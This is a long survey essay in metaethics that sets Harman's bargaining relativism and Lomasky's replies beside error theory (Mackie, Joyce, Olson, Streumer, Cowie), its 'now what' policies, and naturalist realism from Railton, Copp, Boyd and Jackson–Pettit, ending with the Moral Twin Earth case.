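Negotiation over the word can end in one of two ways. Bob and Sally may share some purpose for the word, such as keeping the peace, and if there is a fact about which use serves that purpose better, one of them is mistaken. If they share no such purpose, they still have incompatible plans for the word, which is a disagreement in attitude. Either way, the theory plausibly describes how people argue, but it needs something other than words to explain their final disagreement.

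### Bargaining

Harman also suggests that moral argument resembles bargaining, an idea he debates with Judith Jarvis Thomson in a book they wrote together (Harman and Thomson 1996). He compares moral disagreements to disagreements about what to pay for a house, since he thinks they have no correct answer in advance except relative to a moral framework. A buyer and a seller can give reasons, make concessions and reach a price without either having been wrong beforehand. Bob and Sally might similarly settle on a law that permits abortion up to a certain week and lets doctors refuse to perform it. Thomson, who defends moral objectivity, compares some moral disagreements to a disagreement about whether a house has a ghost.

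Harman thinks this explains why most people treat the duty not to harm others as stronger than the duty to help them. For example, they believe a doctor may not cut up one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, although they think doctors should save as many patients as they can. If morality came from sympathy alone, this belief would be odd, since five deaths are worse than one.

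His explanation is that moralities are compromises between people with unequal power and wealth. Everybody gains from a rule against harm, so everybody can accept a strong one. A strong rule of mutual aid would mostly benefit the poor and weak, while the rich and strong would do most of the helping and get little back. The rich and strong will therefore insist on a weaker rule, and the poor and weak will have to settle for it.

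Loren Lomasky, a philosopher who defends natural rights, doubts that the bargaining would go this way. In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, he asks why the rich would accept even a weak duty to help. Suppose that a rich man would lose 8 and gain 1 under a strong rule of aid. Under a rule a quarter as strong, he would lose 2 and gain 0.25, which is still a net loss, though a smaller one. Lomasky's doubt also applies to the rule against harm, because a man who is strong but poor has little to fear from a neighbour who is rich but weak, and could gain a good deal by robbing him.

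Harman replied that the rich can afford armies. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, answered that the poor are usually more numerous, which also gives them strength. That helps Harman with the first problem, because the rich would have a reason to offer some aid if they feared a revolt. Infants are a worse problem for him, because many societies count killing them as a serious harm even though infants can't threaten anyone.

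Lomasky's best example is Harman's own case of the doctor. Rich and poor are about equally likely to need a new organ, so it is not clear why they would forbid the doctor to take one from a healthy person. Suppose six people know that five of them will need organs and one will be healthy, but not which one. Each has a five in six chance of dying if they forbid the operation, and a one in six chance if they allow it. Harman could say that real bargainers usually know whether they are healthy, and that nobody would go to a hospital that ran such a scheme. The second answer is quite plausible, but it has nothing to do with differences in wealth.

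Lomasky thinks that even if Harman has the history right, learning it would undermine the belief it explains. Someone who learns that the duty to help is weak only because the rich would not concede more is likely to think it should be stronger. Harman objected that this assumes relativism is false. Lomasky agreed, but pointed out that Harman had offered the explanation as evidence for relativism, so Harman could not dismiss people's reaction to it by assuming relativism.

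Harman's original paper offers relativists a better reply. Our morality may include the principle that it is wrong to force people in a weak position to accept bad terms. If so, parts of our moral agreement conflict, and we can criticise the weak duty to help by principles we already accept. This explains the unease Lomasky describes without appealing to a standard outside the agreement. The reply would not help the poor in a society whose morality had no such principle.

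### Facing someone who does something terrible

In another of Harman's examples, a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt, and moral arguments against it would only amuse him. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt, because that would imply that he has a reason not to, and he has none. In Harman's view, we can still call him a criminal and an enemy, send the police after him, and say that it is terrible that such murders happen.

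Harman makes a similar claim about Hitler. He thinks it sounds oddly weak to say that it was wrong *of Hitler* to order the extermination of the Jews, and he denies that the enormity of the crime explains this. If Stalin killed millions reluctantly, believing that the alternative was worse, we could sensibly say that he ought not to have done it. Harman thinks the considerations we would be appealing to could not have motivated Hitler.

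Lomasky accepts that it would be odd to lecture the killer, but his explanation is simpler: the lecture would be pointless. He offers two reasons to think it would still make sense. First, if you told the killer that he ought to shoot Ortcutt, he would understand and agree, and if that sentence makes sense, so does its denial. Second, suppose you are talking to a strict Kantian who is horrified by murder but believes that people should keep their promises, including a promise to kill. Telling the Kantian that the killer ought not to shoot Ortcutt could change his mind. Harman could treat the remark to the killer as relative to the gang's own code, but the remark to the Kantian seems to be an ordinary moral judgement about someone who doesn't share our morality.

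Harman's conversations with his students support the same conclusion. He asks them to imagine invulnerable Martians who have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming people. Some students say that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Others insist that it would be, and explain that they had taken "no reason" to mean no selfish reason. Harman takes this answer as strong evidence that those students are not relativists.

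The hardest case for Harman is a second slave society, whose moral agreement contains nothing that condemns slavery. He thinks such a society is unlikely, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to their birth, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. But habit and self-interest could be stronger than that pressure, and then the owners might have no reason to change. Harman would still call the society unjust and slavery bad, but he would not say that it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves. He adds that slaves, unlike animals, can organise and threaten to rebel, which may give the owners a reason to include them in a new agreement. This probably describes how some people have won their rights, but it doesn't help anyone too weak to rebel.

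Many other relativists hold that we judge people by our own standards, not theirs, so they can tell a slave owner that what he is doing is wrong. Assessor relativists can add that he is mistaken when he denies it. Wong might say that a morality that permits slavery is inadequate because it fails to promote the flourishing of the people who live under it. But unless relativists can show this, as Wong hopes to, they have to admit that the owner may be right by his own standards.

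## Error theory and moral argument without moral truths

Error theorists think that no moral claim is true, so they never have to admit, as a relativist may, that a slave owner is right by his own standards. In their view, the owner is mistaken when he says that he is entitled to keep slaves, but an abolitionist is also mistaken when he says that the owner has a duty to free them.

Error theorists reach this conclusion in two steps, which Dines (2023), in *Ethics without errors*, calls conceptual and substantive. The conceptual step identifies a commitment essential to a way of talking, and the substantive step shows that nothing in the world satisfies it. Dines takes an example from Richard Joyce. Some Polynesian cultures use the word "tapu" for an uncleanness that people catch from objects, pass on to each other and remove by a ritual such as washing. If nothing has all of these features,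 nothing is tapu, and everyone who has ever called something tapu was wrong.

People can also hold a false belief about something that exists. They once thought that water was an element and that motion was absolute, but water and motion were still real. But someone without magic powers is not a witch. Joyce suggests asking what people use a way of talking for, and whether they could still use it for that without the false belief. People talked about witches to pick out women with supernatural powers, whereas nobody particularly needed motion to be absolute.

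Defenders of the group-preference view treat wrongness like water, as something real that people have misunderstood. Error theorists think it is more like witchcraft.

### Mackie's two arguments

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie observed that European philosophers since Plato had mostly taken values to be both objective, existing whatever anyone wants, and prescriptive, directing people's actions. Mackie believed that ordinary moral language contains the same assumption, a claim about speakers that psychologists have since tried to test. He gave two main arguments that this assumption is false.

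According to Mackie's argument from queerness, objective values would be utterly unlike anything else we know. Lillehammer points out in *The Argument from Queerness* that this is several arguments, each about a feature that seems to have no place in a scientific picture of the world. One feature is authority. Learning that a mushroom is poisonous gives you a reason to leave it alone only if you want to stay well, whereas an objective value would give you a reason to act regardless of what you wanted. Another is the way moral facts depend on ordinary ones. People say that an act is wrong *because* it causes pain for fun, but this "because" seems to be neither logical nor causal. It is also unclear how anyone could detect moral facts, since they don't affect our eyes or instruments.

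The argument from queerness is much stronger if we can explain everything we observe without moral facts. Strangeness alone is weak evidence against them, because physicists believe in some very strange things. But physicists need those things to explain their measurements.

Mackie's argument from relativity begins with the variety of moral codes. He thought scientists disagree because they are guessing from inadequate evidence, whereas moral disagreement reflects different ways of life. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this explanation more plausible than the idea that whole societies have a badly distorted perception of objective values.

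The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Mackie's explanation of moral variety is compatible with moral facts. Children might learn to approve of monogamy by growing up around it, and monogamy might also be right. To conclude that there are no moral facts, Mackie would need a further premise, for example that if there were any, people in good conditions would discover them and agree. Without such a premise, he can still say that moral variety gives us no reason to believe in moral facts. If ways of life also explain why people sometimes agree, as most now do about slavery, then agreement gives us no reason either. This helps an error theorist, but on its own it only supports doubting that there are moral facts, which is weaker than denying it.

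Mackie may not have been an error theorist in today's sense of the term. Berker argues in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that Mackie rejected objective values without rejecting all moral claims. Later philosophers endorse error theory more explicitly.

### Where the error lies

Joyce's *The Myth of Morality* (2001) argues that moral judgments are mistaken about reasons for action. The rules of etiquette tell you not to talk with your mouth full whether or not you want to, but someone who cares nothing for etiquette may have no real reason to obey. A moral obligation is supposed to give people a real reason to act regardless of what they want, and not just within the rules of some institution. Joyce thinks there are no such reasons. He concludes that moral demands are false, because they are supposed to apply to everybody. Harman held something similar about the contented killer from Murder,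 Incorporated, but concluded that moral demands do not apply to him.

Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, finds three independent arguments for error theory in Joyce's *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024). They appeal to a naturalistic picture of the world, to the unreliability of moral intuitions, and to the claim that moral facts would require a kind of responsibility that nobody has. Jaquet rejects all three, the first because it assumes that the world contains only physical facts. Moberger and Olson (2025), in *How to Argue for the Error Theory*, are more sympathetic to error theory but think that Mackie makes a better case than Joyce does against non-natural moral facts.

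Sinclair (2025), in *Richard Joyce's Argument by Elimination for Moral Error Theory*, objects to the conceptual step in Joyce's argument. Joyce argues that ordinary speakers are committed to robust moral facts because they think anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement must believe it. This does seem too quick, since a person who sincerely calls a joke funny presumably believes it is funny, but hardly commits himself to facts about funniness that hold regardless of what makes people laugh.

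Jonas Olson, a Swedish philosopher, thinks the error in moral claims concerns the relation of *favouring*. When someone says that an animal's pain counts in favour of helping it, he thinks they are describing a relation that cannot be reduced to anything about desires or effects, and that no such relation exists. He accepts "If you want to catch the train, leave now", because this can be a plain claim about what the listener wants and how to get it. Cowie (2022), in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*, notes that Olson regards the absence of irreducible favouring as "metaphysical bedrock" and admits that this will not persuade people who believe in it.

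Bart Streumer's argument for error theory starts from the common assumption that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some descriptive way, such as who gets hurt. If rightness were a property, there would then be a descriptive property, perhaps an enormously complicated one, that belonged to exactly the same acts in every possible situation. Streumer thinks that properties which necessarily belong to the same things are identical, so rightness would have to be a descriptive property. But, as Dines explains, Streumer also argues that nothing could determine which descriptive property the word "right" picks out. He therefore concludes that there is no property of rightness.

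A defender of the group-preference view can accept everything up to that last claim. Her candidate for the descriptive property is being what informed humanity would want, and she must then explain why the word "right" refers to it. Yudkowsky's account of reference gives her an answer if it works, but anyone who doesn't think it works will find Streumer's challenge hard to meet.

### Why informed wants are not enough

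Suppose that informed humanity would want nobody to own slaves. An error theorist can accept this and still think that the defender has changed the subject. If a slave owner asks why he should do what informed humanity would want, the defender can give him a reason only if he cares about other people's wishes or would care if he knew more. Otherwise, she can only tell him that his conduct is "wrong" as she uses the word. The abolitionist meant that the owner had to free his slaves *whether or not he cared*, and error theorists think that no fact about wants has this authority.

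Lutz (2014), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, explains the dispute by distinguishing negotiable from non-negotiable commitments. If an all-powerful and perfectly good creator existed but had never given Moses the Ten Commandments, we would say that God had not done something people credit him with. If the creator were not good, we would say that he was not God. Error theorists think that authority is non-negotiable for morality in the same way that goodness is for God.

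Finlay, in *The Error in the Error Theory*, agrees with error theorists that nothing has absolute authority, but denies that moral judgements presuppose such authority. Even if people do assume it, he argues, this does not affect what makes their claims true, just as the old belief in absolute motion did not make it false that a cart had moved. David Lewis took a position between Mackie's and Finlay's. He thought that Mackie was right strictly speaking, but that, loosely speaking, we may give the name "value" to something that deserves it imperfectly.

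Joyce asks what moral language is for. One use is to work out rules people can live with, and informed wants could help with that. They are less suited to another use, which is condemning people who don't care about the rules. There may be no fact about whether something that serves only part of the purpose of moral language should still be called morality. If so, error theorists and defenders of the group-preference view disagree less about the world than about how loosely the word "morality" can be used.

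### What "not wrong" means

Moore's argument does not count against error theory. Error theorists think Bob says abortion has a certain property and Sally denies it, so the two contradict each other. Two villagers who argue about whether their neighbour Agnes is a witch also have a real disagreement, even though there are no witches.

Bob's claim that abortion is wrong is then false. If that made abortion morally permissible, the same reasoning would make the Holocaust permissible too, which would be a horrifying thing to believe. Cowie, in *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, explains why error theorists need not believe it. They think that nothing has any moral status, so they accept the statement "It is not true that the Holocaust was morally problematic." For the same reason, they reject the statement "The Holocaust was morally unproblematic," which says that it was morally acceptable.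 Sally is therefore right if she is only denying what Bob said, and mistaken if she is claiming that abortion is morally permissible.

Some logicians object to error theory on the grounds that whatever is not impermissible must be permissible. Cowie describes two replies. One is that this principle is itself a very abstract moral claim, and therefore untrue. The other is that moral sentences presuppose something false and so are neither true nor false, as some philosophers think of "The present king of France is bald". Cowie also compares moral status with spiritual purity. If everything that isn't spiritually pure had to be spiritually impure, nobody could reject the idea of spiritual purity altogether, but many people sensibly do.

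Bob and Sally can still argue after they accept error theory, although critics say they would have nothing left to argue about. They still want different laws, and they can argue about facts and consistency, which is all that Ayer thought people ever argued about. Similarly, villagers who stop believing in witches can still argue about whether Agnes poisoned the well. But Bob and Sally can no longer say that the other person must give way even if no fact or argument would change what he or she wants.

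### What to do with moral talk

Error theorists disagree about whether they should keep using moral language. They seem unable to ask this, since it is a question about what they *should* do. Lutz answers that by "should" he means only what would serve aims that nearly everyone has, such as having true beliefs and getting along with friends. In his example, Rachel is watching a news report about a serial killer and says to her friend Errol, an error theorist, "God, this is awful! Isn't that right, Errol?"

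| Policy | What error theorists would do | What would become of Bob and Sally's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Abolitionism | Give up moral talk and moral thought. | They would say what they want, argue about the facts and look for a law they can both live with. |
| Fictionalism | Talk and think as if some acts were wrong, without believing it. | They would argue as they do now, but drop the act if someone asked them in all seriousness. |
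| Conservationism | Believe moral claims in daily life and reject them in philosophical discussion. | They would argue sincerely until somebody brought up metaethics. |
| Negotiationism | Keep moral belief, but consider when to moralise and how strongly. | Bob would ask himself whether calling abortion wrong would help or only make Sally angry. |
| Substitutionism | Keep the words, but use them to talk about something real. | They could argue about what informed humanity would want. |

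Richard Garner, the best-known living abolitionist, and Ian Hinckfuss, who defended abolitionism in the 1980s, thought that morality does more harm than good. Hinckfuss blamed it for propping up elites and rigid hierarchies. Morris (2025), in a review of Joyce's *Morality*, cites a 2016 study of attitudes in 33 nations by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee. Approval of violence was below average in eight of the ten countries where people emphasised morality least, and above average in seven of the ten where they emphasised it most. This is suggestive, but poverty or a recent war might make people both more moralistic and more tolerant of violence. Morris also holds morality responsible for the deaths in war because no large war takes place without moral arguments, but the same reasoning would make language responsible too.

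The historical evidence is mixed as well. Cannon's review of *The End of Morality*, a collection that Garner and Joyce edited in 2019, reports Jessica Isserow's reply that ideology, ignorance and lack of empathy did more than moral belief to cause the great atrocities, and that moral belief drove the campaigns against slavery. The moral abolitionists in the book all oppose oppression and want others to do the same, and Lillehammer, in his own review, could not see why this isn't moralising under another name. Errol would have a more immediate problem, since when Rachel asked her question he would have to either say nothing or lecture her.

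Joyce wants to keep the benefits of moral thinking without the false beliefs. He compares the error theorist to Janet, whose ultimate aim is to be happy. She will be happier if she forgets about happiness and collects stamps as if stamps mattered for their own sake. Error theorists could distract themselves from what they believe and let moral rules guide them in daily life. A firm rule against stealing protects them from temptation better than deciding afresh each time whether to steal.

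Lutz objects that even a devoted fan of Sherlock Holmes does not run to Baker Street to warn him about Moriarty. If a story about wrongness stops someone from stealing, he is treating the story as true. Joyce can answer that he has good reason to act on the story because doing so serves his interests, much as Janet's pretence serves hers. But the pretence may be hard to keep up. In *What Should Fictionalists Say About…?*, Ingram compares it to trying to forget that you are going bald by collecting hats. He points out that stamps don't remind Janet of happiness, whereas moral thoughts could easily remind an error theorist that nothing is wrong.

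Olson's conservationism recommends that error theorists keep their moral beliefs rather than pretend to have them. Errol would sincerely agree with Rachel, and would remember that he is an error theorist when he went back to doing philosophy. Olson thinks people often hold conflicting beliefs like these, for instance when they know that a politician is a liar but still find themselves believing her speech. Lutz replies that someone whom the speech wins over has briefly changed his mind, and that deliberately holding beliefs you consider false is irrational. Olson could concede that it is irrational and say that the benefits are worth it. He may be right, but this is an odd recommendation for people who became error theorists because they cared about the truth.

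Björn Eriksson and Olson later proposed negotiationism, which Eriksson also defends in *Moral Practice in a Worthless World* (2018) as a mixture of the other policies. They accept that moralising sometimes does harm and advise people to judge when to do it and how intensely. Cannon objects that nobody can be moved by a moral belief and at the same time ask whether expressing it would be useful. But people do something like this when they keep quiet about a relative's conduct at a family dinner while still disapproving of it. The difficulty is greater if the error theorist also has to decide when to *have* the belief.

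### Informed preferences as a replacement

Lutz favours substitutionism. He advises error theorists to use moral words for whatever comes closest to satisfying their old moral concept. In the version he works out, Errol says "Yes, that serial killer is awful" and means that he strongly disapproves of the killer. Rachel will take him to mean more, so he misleads her slightly, but she mostly wants to know whether he shares her horror. Lutz compares Errol to a man on a scavenger hunt for figures with four equal sides, whose partner can't tell a rhombus from a square. The man points to a rhombus and says "There's a square", which is false but directs his partner to the kind of figure they are both looking for.

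If Errol's words are about his own attitudes, he and Rachel can no longer contradict each other about what is wrong. Lutz thinks disagreement in attitude is enough for everyday purposes. An error theorist who wants more could replace wrongness with what informed humanity would oppose. Bob and Sally could then contradict each other again, and either could be mistaken. The main feature people expect of moral facts that this would lack is authority over those who don't care. Lutz mentions that Peter Railton similarly suggested reforming the moral concept along the lines of an ideal-adviser theory.

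The replacement concept has the same drawbacks as the group-preference view. Errol knows that he disapproves of the killer, but he would have to guess what informed humanity would want, and outsiders would still depend on the group's kindness. An error theorist who objected to these drawbacks could choose another concept, since she never claimed that this one was morality.

Substitutionism is hard to distinguish from the views closest to it. Dines argues that it fits badly with the reasons for being an error theorist. If a substitute can do everything people needed morality for, it is tempting to say that it *is* morality and that there was no error. By contrast, Jaquet, in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, thinks that replacing moral judgements with beliefs about non-moral facts amounts to abolishing them. An error theorist who adopted the group-preference standard would therefore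 argue about abortion exactly as a defender of the group-preference view does, and the two would disagree only about whether they were still talking about right and wrong.

### Moral certainty

Many people are surer that it is wrong to torture babies for fun than they could be of any philosophical premise. They say that if error theory implies this isn't true, we should reject error theory. The philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and most people who hear his argument reasonably conclude that it contains a mistake, even if they can't find it.

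Error theorists often reply by explaining where our moral certainty comes from. If evolution or upbringing would have made us certain that torture is wrong whether or not it is, our certainty is poor evidence that it is wrong. Cowie, who defends error theory, admits that this reply has little effect. He has yet to meet anyone who thought the wrongness of the Holocaust was a serious objection to error theory and changed their mind after hearing what caused the belief.

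His own reply is that everyone has to give up some firm moral convictions. Most people think that you may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but may not push a man in front of it to save the five. Frances Kamm has worked out a principle that fits such cases, which says roughly that you may kill if the act that kills also saves the others, but not if the death is the means of saving them. Shelly Kagan objects that this distinction does not seem to matter morally, any more than the day of the week on which you act. Anyone who believes in moral truths must either accept that it does matter or give up a firm conviction about one of the cases.

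This helps the error theorist less than Cowie hopes. Giving up a conviction about trolleys is uncomfortable, but giving up the conviction that torturing babies is wrong is much harder. Cowie allows that error theory may come out "a bit worse" here and relies on its advantages elsewhere, such as not needing any strange facts. So the objection from certainty does not refute error theory, but it means that the argument from queerness and its successors have to be very good.

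### Reasons for belief

The other main objection is that these arguments prove too much. If no reasons apply to people regardless of what they want, nobody has such a reason to believe what the evidence supports. Evidence that the earth is round would give someone who preferred a flat earth no reason to believe it is round. Error theorists would also have to say there is no reason to believe error theory.

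Lutz can answer that reasons for belief depend on aims too. Nearly everyone wants true beliefs, and following the evidence is the way to get them. On this view, people usually have reason to follow the evidence, but a person who doesn't care about the truth of some matter has no reason to follow the evidence on it. Many philosophers find that implication hard to accept.

Olson and Streumer extend their error theories to reasons for belief. Williams writes in *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism* that Streumer's theory covers every judgement about what anyone ought to do or believe. Streumer accepts that there is no reason to believe his theory, which does not make it false. He adds that nobody can believe it, because a person cannot hold a belief while thinking that there is no reason to hold it. He takes this to support the theory, since it would explain why people find it so hard to accept.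 Several critics, including Olson, think that people can believe it. A supporter might also say that evidence can make the theory probable even if nobody ought to believe what is probable. Cowie warns that this reply may not be available, because without norms for belief it is unclear what makes one thing more probable than another on the evidence.

Error theorists of this sort cannot even advise each other to be fictionalists or abolitionists, if advice is about what one ought to do. Williams suggests that they instead state which policy would satisfy their desires. Someone who wants to get along with Rachel, and is told which policy would help, is likely to adopt it without first asking for a reason to do what he wants.

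Cowie's *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* avoids the problem by starting from conflicts within morality. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that five principles about the value of populations cannot all be true. One is that, other things being equal, a population whose members are all equally well off is better than a population of the same size in which everyone is worse off than they are. Another is that adding people with good lives is never worse than adding a certain number of people with terrible ones. The other three are more complicated but also hard to deny. Normally we would drop one of the five, but Cowie argues that we cannot do this if they are all true by definition, as "Bachelors are unmarried" is. In that case the concept of a better population is inconsistent, and nothing satisfies it. Because the conflict concerns populations, it doesn't threaten reasons for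 belief.

The argument works only if the principles are true by definition, but someone who rejects one of them does not seem to have misunderstood the word "better". A defender of the group-preference view has a particular reason to doubt that they are true by definition. If "better" refers to what informed humanity would want, informed people who studied the proof might decide which of the five principles they cared about least and give it up.

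## Realism that finds moral facts in the natural world

Error theorists look for facts that would give people reasons to act regardless of what they want, and find none in nature. Naturalist realists answer that moral facts do not have to give such reasons. In their view, wrongness is a natural property, like being poisonous, and people can discover it by ordinary investigation. Many of the facts they have in mind concern what people need and want, which brings them close to the group-preference view. But they deny that something is right because anyone wants it, or would want it under ideal conditions.

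### What is good for Lonnie

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), starts with what is good for one person. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels wretched and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no defects of reasoning. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were back in Lonnie's position. He doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself as he is now, because Lonnie-Plus already has full knowledge and has no use for the information that Lonnie badly needs. For Lonnie's position, Lonnie-Plus would choose clear liquids.

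So far Lonnie resembles Harsanyi's Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine. But Railton adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks. Lonnie-Plus chooses clear liquids because of those facts, and his choice does not make them good for Lonnie. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows all the relevant physics and is one-fifth confident that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. She is that confident because the objective probability is one fifth, and her confidence does not determine that probability. Firth's ideal observer, by contrast, makes an act right by approving of it.

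Railton's account may still depend on wants more than he admits. Dehydration is a condition of the body, but the account must also explain why relieving it is good for Lonnie. The explanation seems to be that an informed Lonnie would want relief. If Lonnie-Plus were content for Lonnie to stay ill, it is hard to see how the same facts about his body could make clear liquids good for him. *Realism Moral* (2014) accordingly groups Railton with Firth and others who identify value with what people would prefer or approve of, in some cases under better conditions.

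Another of Railton's reasons for treating interests as real is that they explain things. Suppose Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. He feels better, and after several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. His wants have moved towards what is good for him, although he never learned that he was dehydrated.

### Counting everyone's interests

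Railton then defines an act as right if it would be rational to approve of it, given full and vivid information, when the interests of everyone affected count equally. If abortion fails this test, Bob is correct about it, and otherwise Sally is. They could investigate much of what they would need to know, such as how bans affect women's lives. They would find it harder to decide whether a foetus has interests, since nobody can easily say what a fully informed foetus would want.

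Railton's theory protects outsiders better than the group-preference view does. When insiders consider robbing an outsider, Railton counts the outsider's loss in full, however little they care about him. A reformer who condemns meat-eating could also be right even if humanity, once informed, would go on eating beef, provided that cattle's interests count. But Railton adds interests together, so the combined gains of many insiders could still outweigh the outsider's loss.

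Railton builds impartiality into his definition of the moral point of view, as Firth built it into his observer. He defends this by observing that moral assessment differs from other kinds partly because the strongest party's interests do not always prevail. That is true, but it falls well short of showing that everyone's interests count equally. Railton acknowledges that his argument both presupposes and defends a particular moral theory.

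Railton also tries to show that rightness, like Lonnie's interests, can explain events. A builder may say that a roof collapsed because the rafters ought to have been thicker, and this is a good explanation. In the same way, a society that discounts the interests of one group is liable to unrest, even if everyone in it, including that group, believes it is just. The unrest puts pressure on the society to take more account of the group. Railton's examples include revolts against the feudal estates and campaigns for the vote. He does not think progress is inevitable. Plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years, and children and future generations cannot revolt.

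A critic can object that people's frustrated needs explain the unrest, and that calling the arrangement wrong adds nothing to the explanation. Railton answers that chemists still explain reactions by valence, the combining power of atoms, although physicists can explain valence in turn. This answer is fair if there are useful generalisations about injustice, as there are about valence. That is not obvious, because a strong group with a slight grievance may cause more trouble than a weak group that suffers terribly.

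Railton's realism also gives morality less authority than many people expect it to have. He discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can admit that his attitude is unjust and still ask why that should matter to him. Railton thinks the knave may be making no mistake, and that moral standards apply to him even if he has no reason to obey them. An error theorist like Joyce would say that what Railton calls "wrong" is not really wrongness.

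The theory is realist about rightness, which does not vary with what any group thinks or would want. An informed majority could therefore favour something wrong. The theory is less clearly realist about interests, because each interest that goes into the total seems to depend on what the person who has it would want.

### What a society needs

David Copp moves further from wants by basing morality on the needs of societies. On his society-centred theory, the true moral code for a society is the one that would best serve its needs, such as the survival of its population, cooperation among its members and peace with its neighbours. A society can need peace even if its members would prefer war, and the theory doesn't require working out what they would want if they knew more.

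On this theory, Bob is right if the code that would best serve his society forbids abortion. Whether it does may depend partly on demography, since a society with too few children might need a ban, while an overcrowded one might need to permit abortion. If Bob and Sally belong to societies with different needs, both may be right, and Moore's complaint applies again. Copp is therefore a realist about which code serves a society best, but what is right still varies from one society to another, as relativists say.

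It is also unclear how well Copp's theory protects the weak. Like Wong's, it may have to allow a caste society that runs smoothly. Copp could reply that resentment threatens cooperation, but this reply, like Railton's account of unrest, depends on the victims being able to cause trouble.

### The property behind the word

Richard Boyd compares "good" to "water" instead of defining it. "Water" referred to H₂O all along because that was the stuff people were dealing with. In his view, "good" likewise refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word. Väyrynen stresses in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd requires more than a causal connection, because the property must influence people in a way that tends, over time, to make what they say with the word approximately true of it.

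Boyd suggests that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including love, friendship, health and control over one's own life. If he is right about reference, Bob and Sally refer to the same property when they say "wrong", even though both may have a very poor idea of what it is, and one of them is correct about whether abortion has it. Boyd points out that physicists before Einstein were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly mistaken about space and time.

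Boyd's theory is the most clearly realist of the naturalist theories considered here, because nothing becomes good by being what anyone would want. Its drawback is that it makes the subject matter of morality depend on the causal history of a word. Thrasymachus, who thought that justice is whatever serves the stronger, could say that the interests of rulers have regulated the word "just" from the beginning. Boyd can reasonably reply that people tend to stop calling an arrangement just once they see that it serves only the rulers. But his theory then depends on the truth of a claim about how people respond to what they learn.

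### Filling the role of "wrong"

Frank Jackson's moral functionalism is, with Railton's theory, among those that Arbital lists as closest to extrapolated volition. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, explain that moral words get their meanings from "folk morality", the network of moral beliefs that ordinary people share. It includes:

- links between ordinary descriptions and moral ones, such as the belief that killing is typically wrong;
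- links between moral ideas, such as the belief that doing what is best is always permissible;
- links between moral beliefs and conduct, such as the fact that people who think they ought to give up meat tend to become vegetarians.

Suppose that we write all of this down as one long statement *T* and replace every moral word in it with a variable, putting *x*₁ wherever "wrong" occurred. Then

> an act is wrong if and only if there are properties *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is true and the act has *x*₁.

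The right-hand side of the definition now contains no moral words. A detective can similarly define "the burglar" as whoever broke the window, took the silver and left through the garden, and then find out who that was. Utilitarians, who think people should produce as much happiness as possible, are in effect proposing that producing the most happiness is what fits the moral definition. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could explain away every clash with our considered judgements, they would have won the argument and no further question would remain.

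Present moral opinion contains contradictions, so Jackson and Pettit refer to "mature folk morality", the theory that people would reach after thinking the contradictions through. Bob is right if abortion has the property that fills the role of "wrong" in that theory. This resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but he asks what people would want, while Jackson and Pettit ask which theory people would accept and what in the world would make it true.

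Jackson and Pettit say that functionalism is not realist as it stands. It explains what something must be like to be right, without implying that anything is like that. Someone who insists that believing an act is right must by itself make a person want to do it might conclude that no property fits this description, and become an error theorist. Jackson and Pettit prefer to relax the description. People once thought that atoms could not be split, and when physicists split them, people sensibly kept the word "atom" and dropped the requirement that atoms be indivisible.

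Jackson and Pettit also admit that there may be no single mature folk morality. People might end up with several theories that agree about a great deal but not about everything, and some moral disputes would then be merely verbal. They regard this as a real drawback but think that every theory of moral language has it. As with any word, we have to find out whether an English speaker means by "morally good" what a Croatian speaker means by "moralno dobro". But this does not show that all theories make merely verbal disputes equally common.

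### Two planets

The British philosopher R. M. Hare described the underlying difficulty in 1952. He imagined groups that all use "good" to commend people and actions, but by standards that hardly overlap. If "good" named a property, it would apparently name a different one in each group, and the groups would only seem to disagree. Hare thought that they would really disagree. He concluded that "good" mainly serves to commend, and that moral disagreements are more like conflicts between commands than between beliefs.

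The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Boyd can avoid this conclusion. Hare's argument works if a word must refer to whatever makes most of its users' claims true. But on Boyd's theory, a group can be wrong about goodness most of the time and still be talking about it, so Hare's groups may all refer to the same thing.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons therefore devised a case, in papers published from 1991 onwards, in which Boyd cannot give this answer. They adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam about a planet just like ours, except that its lakes and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, that looks and behaves like water. Putnam argued that the people there use "water" to refer to XYZ. If one of them denied that a glass of H₂O was "water", he would not be contradicting us. Horgan and Timmons ask us to imagine Moral Twin Earth instead:

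1. Its inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" in the same role as we do. They use the words to reason about people's well-being, generally do what they call right, and treat it as especially important.
2. Different properties regulate the words on the two planets. On Earth, let us suppose, "right" tracks whatever produces the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth it tracks whatever follows a rule that one could will everyone to follow.
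3. On Boyd's theory, "right" therefore refers to one property on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth.
4. An Earthling says that it is right to kill one innocent person to save many others, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says that it is not. On Boyd's theory, both can be speaking truly.
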